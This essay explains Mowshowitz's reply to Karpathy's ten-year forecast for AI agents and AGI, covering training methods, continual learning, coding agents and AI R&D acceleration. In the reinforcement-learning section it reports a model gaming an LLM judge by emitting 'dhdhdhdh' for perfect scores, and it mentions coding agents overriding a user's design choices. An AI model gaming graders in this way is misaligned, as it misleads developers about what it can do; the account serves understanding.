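# Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Andrej Karpathy's ten-year timeline for AI agents and AGI

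## What Karpathy said in October 2025 and what Mowshowitz answered

Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher and teacher who helped found OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In October 2025 he told an interviewer that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work by themselves, were about a decade away from being worth employing. Many people took this as a forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any work a person can. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, soon replied with a long commentary. He thought useful agents would arrive in far less than a decade, and that a decade to AGI, if that was what Karpathy meant, was very little time.

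The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, on 17 October. It lasts nearly two and a half hours and covers evolution, economic growth, self-driving cars and schools.

Karpathy had worked on several of the things he was asked to predict. By his own account, he was a research scientist at OpenAI from 2015 to 2017 and tried to build an agent there that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks that attempt came years too early. From 2017 to 2022 he was director of AI at Tesla, where he led the computer vision team for Autopilot, the company's driving software. He returned to OpenAI for a year or so in 2023. He is also well known as a teacher. He designed Stanford's first deep learning course, which grew from 150 students in 2015 to 750 in 2017, and he makes videos explaining how language models work. Just before the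 interview he had released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small ChatGPT, and coding agents had helped him little in writing it. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, on the team that does the first and largest stage of training for its Claude models, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

Mowshowitz does not build AI systems. He was a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, worked at the trading firm Jane Street and ran a medical research company. His newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, includes a very long weekly AI update. He tells new readers that it also covers catastrophic and existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future, and that he hopes they will stay for that part. His reply to Karpathy, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast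 With Andrej Karpathy*, goes through the interview in order, paraphrasing each point and then giving his reaction. Many reactions are only a line or two long, and some are jokes. Several times he calls a technical problem easy without explaining how he would solve it, which makes those parts of his case hard to check.

### How a language model is made and used

Their argument is about large language models (LLMs), the technology inside ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set most of the weights in a first stage called pre-training. They feed the network an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the internet, and have it predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word). An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. Karpathy thinks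 the network gains two separate things this way: knowledge, and general skills such as recognising and continuing a pattern. Because pre-training amounts to imitating what people have written, he calls the resulting models "ghosts" rather than animals.

Karpathy calls what a model keeps in its weights a "hazy recollection" of the internet. Patel gave the example of Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. He calculated that the 70-billion-weight version can store about 0.07 bits per token of training text.

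The user's question, any attached documents and the model's own replies all go into the context window, the text the model can attend to at one time. On Patel's figures, the model holds about 320 kilobytes for each token in the window, some 35 million times as much as for each token of pre-training data. Karpathy compares the context window to a person's working memory. A model asked about a book that was only in its pre-training data will give a roughly right answer, and it will give a much better one if the relevant chapter is pasted in. But each new session begins with an empty window and the same weights, so the model keeps nothing from the last session unless somebody puts it back in. Karpathy counts the lack of continual learning, which is lasting learning from experience after training has ended, among the main faults of today's models.

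After pre-training, developers train the model further to make it useful. One method is to have it imitate good answers. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. Karpathy explains RL with a maths problem whose answer the developers already know. If the model attempts the problem a hundred times and three attempts reach the right answer, training makes every token in those three more likely in future, including the tokens in any mistaken steps along the way. The newsletter Understanding AI credits RL with the "reasoning" models of late 2024, which write out long working before they answer, and with the agents that followed.

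Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. The model writes a command, for example to open a file or run a test. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the context window. The model then reads the result and writes the next command. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex worked this way for programming in 2025. Karpathy used such agents every day and called them extremely impressive.

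### A year of agents or a decade of them

Karpathy's phrase "the decade of agents" was a response to people in the industry calling 2025 the "year of agents". He could not remember who started the slogan, but he thought it was an over-prediction. Mowshowitz attributes it to Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI with Karpathy and others, among other people. An early version is the headline of Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), which reported remarks that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, made at Davos that January. Weil said ChatGPT would go from answering questions to doing things in the real world. His examples, as Cal Newport recalls in *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, were filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just made a much larger prediction, that the first agents might "join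 the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The slogan was therefore loose enough from the beginning to cover anything from booking a hotel to holding down a job.

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel to think of an agent as "an employee or an intern" and to ask when he would rather give some of his staff's work to Claude or Codex. Karpathy said Patel wouldn't do so yet, because "they just don't work". He said the models weren't intelligent enough, handled anything besides text poorly, couldn't operate a computer properly, and forgot whatever they were told. He thought fixing all of this would take about a decade. Asked why a decade and not one year or fifty, he relied on intuition from some fifteen years in the field.

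Karpathy defined AGI more than an hour later. He still uses the definition he remembers from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do "any economically valuable task at human performance or better". He added that people nearly always exclude physical work, leaving only what a person could do at a computer from home. He called this a major concession because he guessed that remote work makes up just 10 to 20 percent of the economy (Mowshowitz thinks the share is far higher). Even 10 to 20 percent would be a few trillion dollars a year in the United States alone.

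Karpathy put no date on AGI in that passage. He had given the decade as his answer to a question about agents, and the episode's title applied it to AGI. So did press coverage, such as Roytburg's (2025) *Fortune* article *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, which reported him as saying that AGI was at least a decade off.

How much the slide matters depends on which half of "an employee or an intern" one goes by. An agent that could replace any employee who works at a screen would be AGI, with the usual exception for physical work, while one that could do an intern's job would fall far short of AGI and should arrive sooner. Karpathy did not choose between the two. Mowshowitz noticed this and guessed that Karpathy counts a system as an agent only if it is more or less an AGI. If he is right, much of the disagreement over agents is about what the word means.

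The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had run into the same difficulty within a day of the interview. He had only just accepted 2025 as the year of agents when he heard Karpathy say it would take ten years. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a blog note named after the interview, Willison (2025) traced the clash to definitions. By "agent" he meant a model that runs tools in a loop, and he said good coding agents of that kind were "here already". He agreed that agents that learn on the job and replace a human being were not going to appear in 2025. The two men hardly differed on the facts about the products they were both looking at.

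A few months after the October interview, Karpathy was doing most of his programming by giving agents instructions in English. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* (2026) quotes him as concluding that Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. That is a large change of mind about agents in Willison's sense. It is weaker evidence about agents in the sense of a hired employee, since programming is one job and Karpathy was still directing the work.

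### Where ten years stood among the forecasts

Roytburg's article quotes one of the wilder reactions to the interview, from the head of a prediction-market company, who wrote that if this didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Karpathy answered on 18 October with a long post on X, where he cleared up part of the ambiguity by applying the ten years to AGI himself. He wrote that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". ("Bullish" is traders' slang for optimistic; a timeline is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive.) He also described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than those heard at an AI house party in San Francisco or on Twitter, though still optimistic next to those of a growing crowd of sceptics and "deniers".

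This narrows the dispute considerably. Citing Karpathy as evidence that AGI is far off contradicts his own words, and Mowshowitz does not read him that way either. Mowshowitz writes that Karpathy is not calling AGI far off "in any normal person sense", only disputing the even faster forecasts common in his circles, which Mowshowitz considers fair.

Mowshowitz objected more to Karpathy's claim that people at house parties expected AGI five to ten times sooner than he did. If so, they expected it within one to two years of October 2025, between late 2026 and late 2027. Mowshowitz thought such parties must be crazy. The people he follows expected AGI in four to ten years. By his reckoning, even the timeline behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves, had moved back to about 2029.

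FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) confirms what he said about the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and shows that the estimates of Kokotajlo's colleagues were spread more widely. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the scenario's timeline and had argued for later dates, collected the scenario team's latest public estimates. Most are medians, the dates by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The table lists them beside the predictions of company heads that Roytburg reported.

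| Forecaster | What would arrive | When | Years from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AGI | 2025 or 2026 | about 1 at most |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | 1 to 2 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027* | AGI, loosely defined | 2029 | about 4 |
| Nikola Jurkovic, *AI 2027* | AI able to automate over 95% of the remote jobs of 2022 | about 2029 | about 4 |
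| Sam Altman | AI that surpasses any human in any specialty | by 2030 | about 5 |
| Eli Lifland, *AI 2027* | AGI | about 2032 | about 7 |
| Mowshowitz's circle | AGI | 2029 to 2035 | 4 to 10 |
| Karpathy | AGI, or agents fit to employ | about 2035 | about 10 |

The rows do not all describe the same event, and FutureSearch warns that it is not always clear which outcome the *AI 2027* forecasters had in mind. In this list, the one-to-two-year forecasts that Karpathy was reacting to come from Musk and Amodei, who both run AI companies. Karpathy suspected that some of the industry's optimism was related to raising money. The people who studied the question forecast four to seven years, with wide margins. Lifland put the chance of AGI by 2027 at only 15 to 20 percent. Karpathy's timeline is about one and a half to two and a half times as long as theirs, far less than five or ten times. It also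 falls at the slow end of the range Mowshowitz gives for his own circle.

### The two halves of Mowshowitz's answer

Mowshowitz called a decade "an eternity" for agents. He granted that "year of agents" was premature for 2025, defensible at most for coding, but suggested that 2026 might earn the title, with a larger effect on the world in 2027 and a larger one again in 2028. Outside coding, he thought missing context and clumsiness at particular tasks, especially operating a computer, held agents back more than a lack of intelligence did, and he expected focused work to fix much of that quickly. He found a decade slow for AGI too, "but less crazy". He objected to people taking comfort in that estimate, because ten years is not long to prepare for AGI.

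The two halves are consistent despite the apparent tension, because one concerns useful tools and the other a replacement for human workers in general. Even with the definitions settled and the comparison with house-party timelines set aside, Karpathy and Mowshowitz still disagree about what the models lack, how fast the gaps will close, and whether a slow, gradual arrival of AGI would be calm.

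## Ghosts, not animals: what Karpathy said the models lack

Karpathy (2025) sketched his view of what LLMs are in *Animals vs Ghosts*, a post he published two weeks before the interview appeared. He was responding to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and an earlier guest on Patel's podcast. Sutton wanted AI that learns from experience as animals do, and he doubted that LLMs were the way to get it.

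Sutton's doubts about LLMs amused Karpathy, because LLM researchers treat Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) almost as scripture. In it, Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit ever-cheaper computation eventually win by a large margin. LLMs seemed a perfect example because they improve with more computation, but they also depend on human-written text, which is finite and carries human biases. Sutton preferred what Alan Turing called a "child machine", a system that starts without any of this text, acts in the world and never stops learning from what happens. He thought that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost done.

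Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do that if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained RL system would, so evolution must have encoded much of the skill in its DNA. Developers won't rerun evolution for a computer, but they can train a network to imitate the internet, which brings it to a point where trial and error can begin to work. Karpathy therefore calls pre-training "our crappy evolution". It produces a ghost, "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents".

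In the interview, Patel disputed the comparison between pre-training and evolution. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so he thought evolution must have supplied mainly a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy granted that the point was subtle and that DNA must encode some learning algorithms. Mowshowitz thought evolution also supplied plenty of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. If Patel is right, pre-training copies the less valuable part of what evolution did, and the models' inability to keep learning is their most serious gap.

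The ghost framing doesn't imply a date for AGI. Karpathy suggested that ghosts might be to animals as planes are to birds, permanently different but still "properly world-altering". When an interviewer asked in April 2026 why the distinction mattered, he called it a little philosophical and wasn't sure it had direct practical power (transcript in Karpathy 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). The framing does give a reason to expect uneven progress, because abilities that occur together in an animal need not occur together in an LLM, and somebody may have to build the missing ones deliberately.

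Karpathy also compared the models with the brain part by part, counting the cortex as covered and asking where the hippocampus was. Mowshowitz objected that he wanted to know which capabilities were missing, not which brain parts. That seems fair, since a missing part matters only if it stops the models from doing something.

### Continual learning

In Karpathy's analogy, a person fills a context window during the day, and sleep then moves some of it into the brain's weights. LLMs have no such step. Karpathy could imagine adding one, in which the model would review what had happened, write itself practice material and train on it, perhaps changing only a small subset of its weights for each user.

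The difficulty is that the practice material lacks variety. If you ask an LLM to reflect on a chapter of a book, the result looks reasonable, but if you ask ten times, you get nearly the same reflection each time. Karpathy said ChatGPT knows about three jokes. A model that trains for long on such a narrow range of its own writing gets worse. Mowshowitz wrote that this looked like a "skill issue", gamers' slang for blaming the player instead of the game. He said there were many things he would want to try, but didn't name any. He also wished Karpathy had spent another five minutes, or fifty, explaining the problem.

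Mowshowitz had more doubts about whether continual learning is a separate ability. He cited Dario Amodei's point that, in theory, you can put everything a model needs into its context window. He thought memory tools could do a lot better than that, and that developers had put remarkably little effort into them. He saw the real gap as sample efficiency, meaning how few examples a learner needs to get something right. He saw ways around that too, but said he was "not putting them in this margin", a joke about Fermat's missing proof.

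A commenter on Mowshowitz's post sided with Karpathy for two reasons. The first was that an AI working at a computer must take in video, or at least a stream of screenshots, and one screenshot a second would fill even a 100-million-token window within minutes. The arithmetic looks wrong, since at a thousand tokens per screenshot the window would last more than a day. The second reason is better. Someone playing Super Mario for the first time runs into an enemy and dies. On the second try the player remembers this and thinks about jumping, and by the third the jump is automatic. The game teaches dozens of such lessons, which the player can apply to new problems. A model that relies on its context window is more like an amnesiac who has to consult a book before each decision.

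Mowshowitz and Karpathy are probably describing the same gap. An LLM can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its context window, but it loses the pattern when the session ends. Training has lasting effects but needs vastly more examples. The Mario player learns quickly and keeps what he learns. "Sample efficiency" may well be the right name for this gap, but Mowshowitz's remedy of more context and better notes doesn't produce the player's automatic jump.

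### Supervision through a straw

Karpathy called RL terrible, but said everything before it was much worse. He complained that a model may write for a minute or more on a maths problem, but training uses only whether the final answer was right. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw".

In Karpathy's example of a hundred attempts with three successes, learning whether one attempt succeeded gives about 0.2 bits of information on average, so the whole batch gives only about 19 bits. Training has to spread those bits over every token of a hundred long solutions. Karpathy said that a person would never make a hundred attempts, and after finding the answer would think about which parts had gone well.

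The obvious improvement is to grade each step, and AI companies have tried using a second LLM as the judge. In one case Karpathy described, the scores suddenly became perfect, as if the model had solved all of mathematics. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge's training data had contained nothing like this string, and the judge happened to give it full marks, so training reinforced it. Developers can train the judge to give this string zero, but the new judge will have other flaws. Karpathy thought the field needed perhaps three to five more major changes to its algorithms.

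Mowshowitz agreed that RL, like democracy, is bad but better than the alternatives. He disagreed that people use it only for physical skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop. He thinks they also use it on intellectual tasks, while choosing their own training material. His evidence, which nobody else can check, is that he predicts himself and other people better when he assumes this. He had less to say about the engineering. Giving LLMs something like human review seemed "super doable" to him, and he would charge at least $100 million to work out how. On the problem of fooled judges, he presumed that researchers had already tried his next ten suggestions and failed.

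Both men thought RL had some use. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's December 2025 review of the year, which credits RL on automatically checkable problems with teaching models to break problems into steps and go back over their work. Noisy training can still teach a model a lot if a company can afford enough of it.

### The cognitive core

Karpathy also thinks the models memorise too much. An LLM can memorise a random string after seeing it once or twice, which no person can do, and he considers the human weakness an advantage because it forces people to look for patterns. The largest models have around a trillion weights, and he believes most of those weights are used to memorise the internet, most of which is junk. He would like to strip out the memorised facts and keep a "cognitive core" of about a billion weights that can reason and can recognise when to look something up. He expected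 that in 20 years people could have a very productive conversation with a model of that size. Patel wondered why it would need to be even that big.

Mowshowitz predicts that this idea is wrong. He accepts that a smaller model is cheaper to run, but he thinks a version of himself that was equally clever and knew far less would be "kind of dumb" in practice, as young people often are. He argues that original thinking in particular draws on varied knowledge. He can recall whole games and tournaments of Magic, as star athletes can recall every play, and he would like to remember more than he does.

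Another reader answered that Karpathy's claim is about how today's models learn, not whether knowledge is good in general. RL rewards a right answer however the model got it. If pre-training has already put the answer in the weights, the quickest way to earn the reward is to recall it, and the model gets no practice at reasoning. This mechanism explains what seemed odd in Karpathy's view, and Mowshowitz's examples of well-informed people don't address it. Those examples also don't show that a billion weights would be enough. Karpathy conceded that the core would need some basic knowledge, since nobody can think while looking everything up.

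### The nanochat test

nanochat, the small ChatGPT that Karpathy had just finished, gave him a concrete case of knowledge getting in the way. The program trains a model on eight GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. Each chip works out its own corrections to the weights, and the program must combine them at every step. Programmers normally use a ready-made component for this, Distributed Data Parallel (DDP). Karpathy had left it out and written his own routine. The coding agents couldn't get past this and kept trying to make him use DDP. They also added defensive code he didn't want and called outdated functions. He could clean up after them, he told Patel, but they were "not net useful".

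Coding agents did help Karpathy with a routine report and with rewriting a component in Rust, a programming language he was new to. For the rewrite, he had a working Python version and tests to catch mistakes. For most of the project, which took about a month, he preferred autocomplete, which finishes a line after the programmer types its first letters. He thought the industry was pretending that agents were amazing when their output was "slop".

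Patel connected this to forecasts like *AI 2027*, in which AI systems set off an intelligence explosion by taking over AI research. If agents were worst at code that nobody had written before, they were worst at the work this would require. Karpathy agreed, and said this was why his timelines were a bit longer.

Mowshowitz conceded more here than anywhere else in this part of his commentary. He had seen the same fault in the models. He wrote that it was reasonable for them to assume a programmer uses DDP, but that they couldn't absorb the information that this programmer didn't. He suspected that Karpathy had very high standards and was working on problems unusually ill-suited to the models. Still, he accepted the episode as evidence for longer timelines and a warning against overestimating progress in AI coding. This concession is in tension with his reply on the cognitive core, where he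 didn't accept that knowledge tends to hinder the models.

### Karpathy changes his mind

Karpathy's evidence from nanochat was soon out of date. On 26 December 2025 he posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He sensed that he could be ten times more powerful if he combined the new tools properly, and that failing to do so was a "skill issue", *The guy who coined 'vibe coding' now says he's never felt more behind as a programmer* reported. Mowshowitz had used the same phrase against him two months earlier.

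In November, Karpathy wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand and left 20 percent to agents, and in December the proportions reversed, according to The Decoder. In a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote, with some caveats, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In March he told the podcast No Priors that he had probably not typed a line of code since December.

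That month he also put agents to work on nanochat itself. Karpathy (2026) describes the set-up in *autoresearch*. An agent gets a small version of nanochat and may edit one file, which holds the model and its training procedure. It makes a change, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the change if that number falls and otherwise discards it, then tries another. The loop runs about a hundred experiments in a night, and the human writes only the instructions.

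Fortune (2026) reported that one agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made training a somewhat larger model 11 percent faster. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had tuned models by hand for two decades and thought he had already tuned this code well. The agent found settings that he had forgotten or not adjusted enough, some of which affected one another.

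The gain is real but fairly modest. Karpathy's public record of training times in *nanochat* shows that an earlier switch to a better dataset had cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, more than twice the agent's percentage reduction. Schmid cautions in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that the experiment was small and uncontrolled. The loop also resembles the RL that Karpathy had mocked, with hundreds of attempts, one number at the end of each, and about 3 percent worth keeping. It suits this job because each attempt takes little compute and the number measures what he cares about. He told No Priors that you can't use autoresearch where you can't evaluate the result.

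The agent's task was also somewhat different from the one earlier agents had failed at. In October, Karpathy was writing an unusual program and wanted help that fitted his design. In March, the program already existed, and the agent adjusted it to improve its score. The public version of autoresearch runs on a single GPU, so the DDP problem cannot arise there. But he also ran a larger version on eight GPUs. That version had kept 29 of 276 changes when Garry's List, an investor's site, described it.

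microGPT, Karpathy's attempt to write the training of an LLM as simply as possible in one file, was a closer repeat of the October test. Models still couldn't do it. He kept asking for simpler code, and said in April 2026 that it felt "like pulling teeth". In general, the agents' code worked but was often bloated and brittle. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing this, and guessed that AI companies had simply not rewarded good taste during training.

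### The gaps that remained in 2026

The December change did not come from continual learning. In March 2026 Karpathy said on the No Priors podcast that people still adapted models mostly through the context window, because this took few resources and worked. He said changing the weights was much trickier because it could damage abilities the model already had, and described continual learning as part of a still-developing science.

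Developers had meanwhile moved some way towards Mowshowitz's solution. According to Schmid, the autoresearch agent reads the record of its earlier experiments before planning the next one. Karpathy praised OpenClaw, an agent that keeps running in the background, for having a more sophisticated memory than most agents, and he had LLMs build a wiki from documents he gave them. These systems all learn by keeping good notes. That was enough for two days of useful research, which supports Mowshowitz's view that memory tools can provide much of the learning that agents need. But Sutton wants agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and he and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build them, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

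RL remained the main way of improving the models, and Karpathy blamed it for their unevenness. They improve quickly where a computer can check the answer and AI companies care about the result, but can stagnate elsewhere. A model that could rework 100,000 lines of code might advise him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though he would need to bring the car. Models asked for a joke still gave the same one as three or four years before, that scientists don't trust atoms because they make everything up. The cognitive core remained untested. Karpathy still expected small, specialised models built around one, but admitted he hadn't seen many.

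In April 2026 Karpathy said that agents were "like interns" who had excellent recall but needed supervision. One of his agents had matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, although a customer might pay with one address and sign up with another. So in programming, agents had met the easier half of his "employee or an intern" test about six months after he predicted they would take a decade.

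## Why ten years: steady progress or accelerating progress

Someone could accept every gap on Karpathy's list and still expect engineers to need two years or thirty to close them. When Patel pressed him, Karpathy said the problems were "tractable" but still difficult, and that when he averaged it all out it felt like a decade. He never broke the average into parts, but it seems to rest on his memory of failed forecasts, his five years working on self-driving cars, and his expectation that the next ten years of AI will look much like the last ten.

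In his 15 years in the field, Karpathy had often heard "very reputable people" predict too much too soon. Around 2013, researchers began training programs to play Atari games by trial and error. For several years afterwards, much of the field, including early OpenAI, worked on games as a route to general agents. Karpathy now calls this a misstep. His own web-browsing agent failed too. It had no language model underneath, so it clicked more or less at random and almost never earned a reward to learn from.

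Mowshowitz agreed that researchers had pursued agents too early. But he added that new abilities tend to arrive quickly and with little extra work once the groundwork exists, as it did by 2025. He also thought Karpathy remembered the record selectively. People who promised AGI in three years had been wrong, but progress since about 2018 had been far greater than most people expected. Despite his experience, Karpathy had also made the opposite error of underestimating agents, since he handed most of his programming to them within about two months of saying that they didn't work.

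### The march of nines

Karpathy said he got many of his intuitions from self-driving. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo, Google's self-driving project, took him around Palo Alto in a car that drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. In October 2025 he still considered it unfinished, because Waymo had few cars, lost money on them and kept people in remote centres to help. He would call the problem solved when people no longer needed a driving licence.

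Karpathy explained the delay with what he calls the march of nines. A demo that works 90 percent of the time has its first nine. The second nine is 99 percent, the third is 99.9 percent, and he says "every single nine is a constant amount of work". At Tesla, his team got through two or three nines in five years. At that rate, it would get through four to six in a decade, though Karpathy didn't make this calculation.

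The nines matter for agents because a long task gives them many chances to fail. If an agent must get all 100 steps of a task right and succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time, it finishes the task about 37 percent of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). At 99.9 percent per step, it finishes about 90 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, a very good rate for a demo, it finishes about once in 38,000 attempts.

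This arithmetic assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, and that every mistake ruins the task. But real agents can recover from some mistakes. A coding agent, for example, can run a test, see it fail and try again. If an agent with 99 percent reliability catches and repairs nine out of ten of its own mistakes, only one step in a thousand ends in an unrepaired mistake, and its success on the whole task rises from 37 to 90 percent. The agent has gained a nine without the model getting any better at single steps. However, an agent can only repair mistakes it can notice, and no test would have failed when Karpathy's agent matched payments to accounts by email address.

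How many nines an agent needs also depends on the job. Karpathy granted that many jobs can tolerate errors and that self-driving is an extreme case. But he compared serious software to driving, because one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people. Patel objected that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide with almost no extra work. Moving an AI into a new kind of office work might then be more like taking a self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that work language models really save, but he conceded that software is "a million times easier" to change than anything physical.

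If agents followed the same course as self-driving, they would take much longer than a decade, so the comparison doesn't support a ten-year forecast. Self-driving had taken almost forty years since the Carnegie Mellon truck, and by Karpathy's own standard it wasn't finished. In the march of nines, each nine may take the same effort, but if the effort available each year keeps growing, the nines will come faster and faster. Whether ten years is a sensible guess therefore depends on whether progress in AI is speeding up.

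### LeCun's network, 33 years later

Patel asked whether the models of 2035 would still be transformers, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs. Karpathy answered by looking back ten years. In 2015 researchers were already training large neural networks by making many small corrections to their weights, but the transformer did not yet exist. He expected the networks of 2035 to be similar in outline, different in detail and much bigger. He called this assumption "translation invariance in time".

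Karpathy supported it with an experiment from 2022. In 1989 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues had trained a small network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The original took three days to train on a workstation, while Karpathy's copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 4.1 percent of the test digits. He then applied modern training methods without collecting new data. He changed how the program measured errors and corrected the weights, shifted the images slightly to create variety, and randomly switched off parts of the network during training so that it would memorise less. These improvements, drawn from 33 years of research, lowered the error rate to 1.6 percent, a reduction of about 60 percent.

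After that he ran out of easy improvements. Using seven times as much data with the old methods reduced the error to 2.7 percent, and combining the new data with the new methods reduced it to about 1.3 percent. Much further improvement would probably have required a larger network and more computing power to train it. Karpathy concluded that data, hardware, software and algorithms all have to improve together, and told Patel that their contributions had been "surprisingly equal".

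The experiment is decent evidence that no single ingredient is enough, but poor evidence about speed. It compares only 1989 with 2022, so it can't show whether progress was faster at the end of that period than at the beginning. The task was nearly solved in 1989, which left little room for improvement. Karpathy was also answering a question about what future models would look like, and a field can keep the same basic method for ten years while progressing much faster than before.

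### Mowshowitz's case for acceleration

Mowshowitz did read the passage as a claim about speed, and wondered whether it was the fundamental disagreement between them. He had two objections.

Mowshowitz's smaller point was that progress doesn't need every factor to improve, because developers can make up for a weak one by spending more on the others. He called this "More Dakka", gamers' slang for more firepower. He imagined keeping one of Karpathy's factors, such as the architecture, as it was for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and giving everything else modern techniques and budgets. "What do I get?" he asked. He didn't answer, but presumably he meant a model far better than GPT-3.

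That is probably right for the architecture, since GPT-3 was already a transformer. It is doubtful for the training objective, which he also named as a factor. GPT-3 learned only to predict text, and a developer restricted to that objective couldn't use RL. The result of the LeCun experiment falls between the two men's positions, since extra data made up for only some of what the old algorithms lacked.

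Mowshowitz's larger objection was that AI already speeds up AI research, and will speed it up more as it improves, even if it never fully automates the work. Investment was growing too. He found it "rather crazy" to expect the decade from 2025 to resemble the one from 2015.

He then extended the argument to the whole history of life. Multicellular life took billions of years to appear, something close to human intelligence took hundreds of millions more, and civilisation, industry and computing followed at ever-shorter intervals. This is much weaker than the point about AI research, because AI's effect on AI research has a mechanism and people can measure it. People choose historical milestones in hindsight, and they remember and separate recent events more finely than ancient ones, so almost any list will seem to speed up towards its end. Evolution, farming and microchips also share no mechanism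 that would continue the pattern. Taken literally, the series implies that the next great change is due almost immediately, and another soon after, so it can't help anyone choose between five years and fifteen.

Karpathy did not deny this effect, but saw it as the continuation of something old. Compilers, code editors and search engines also helped programmers build better tools, and each let them do a little less low-level work. Patel pointed out that none of those tools had caused an explosion. Mowshowitz replied that one could look at it this way, but that it wasn't obvious what followed. The comparison with compilers doesn't show how large AI's help is or whether it is growing.

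### How much faster AI research became

Some acceleration was visible before the interview. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but that the doubling time fell to about 185 days in 2024 and about 135 in 2025. Karpathy did not like this measure.

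In November 2026 METR published a more direct test, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, ending in the month of the Karpathy interview. He wrote that the finding was "what has been obviously happening".

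The estimate is imprecise. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where Karpathy too would expect fast progress. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

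If Karpathy's ten-year estimate was correct at the 2025 pace of progress, nine years of work would remain in October 2026. At twice that pace, with no further acceleration, the work would take four and a half years and end in 2031. At 1.4 times the pace it would end in early 2033, and at 1.1 times in late 2034. These dates could be too early, because they treat faster progress on checkable tasks as faster progress on everything. They could also be too late, because they assume the speed-up stops growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers a speed-up that compounds and finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

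The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts several times in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the speed in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) nevertheless moved some forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates only slightly earlier.

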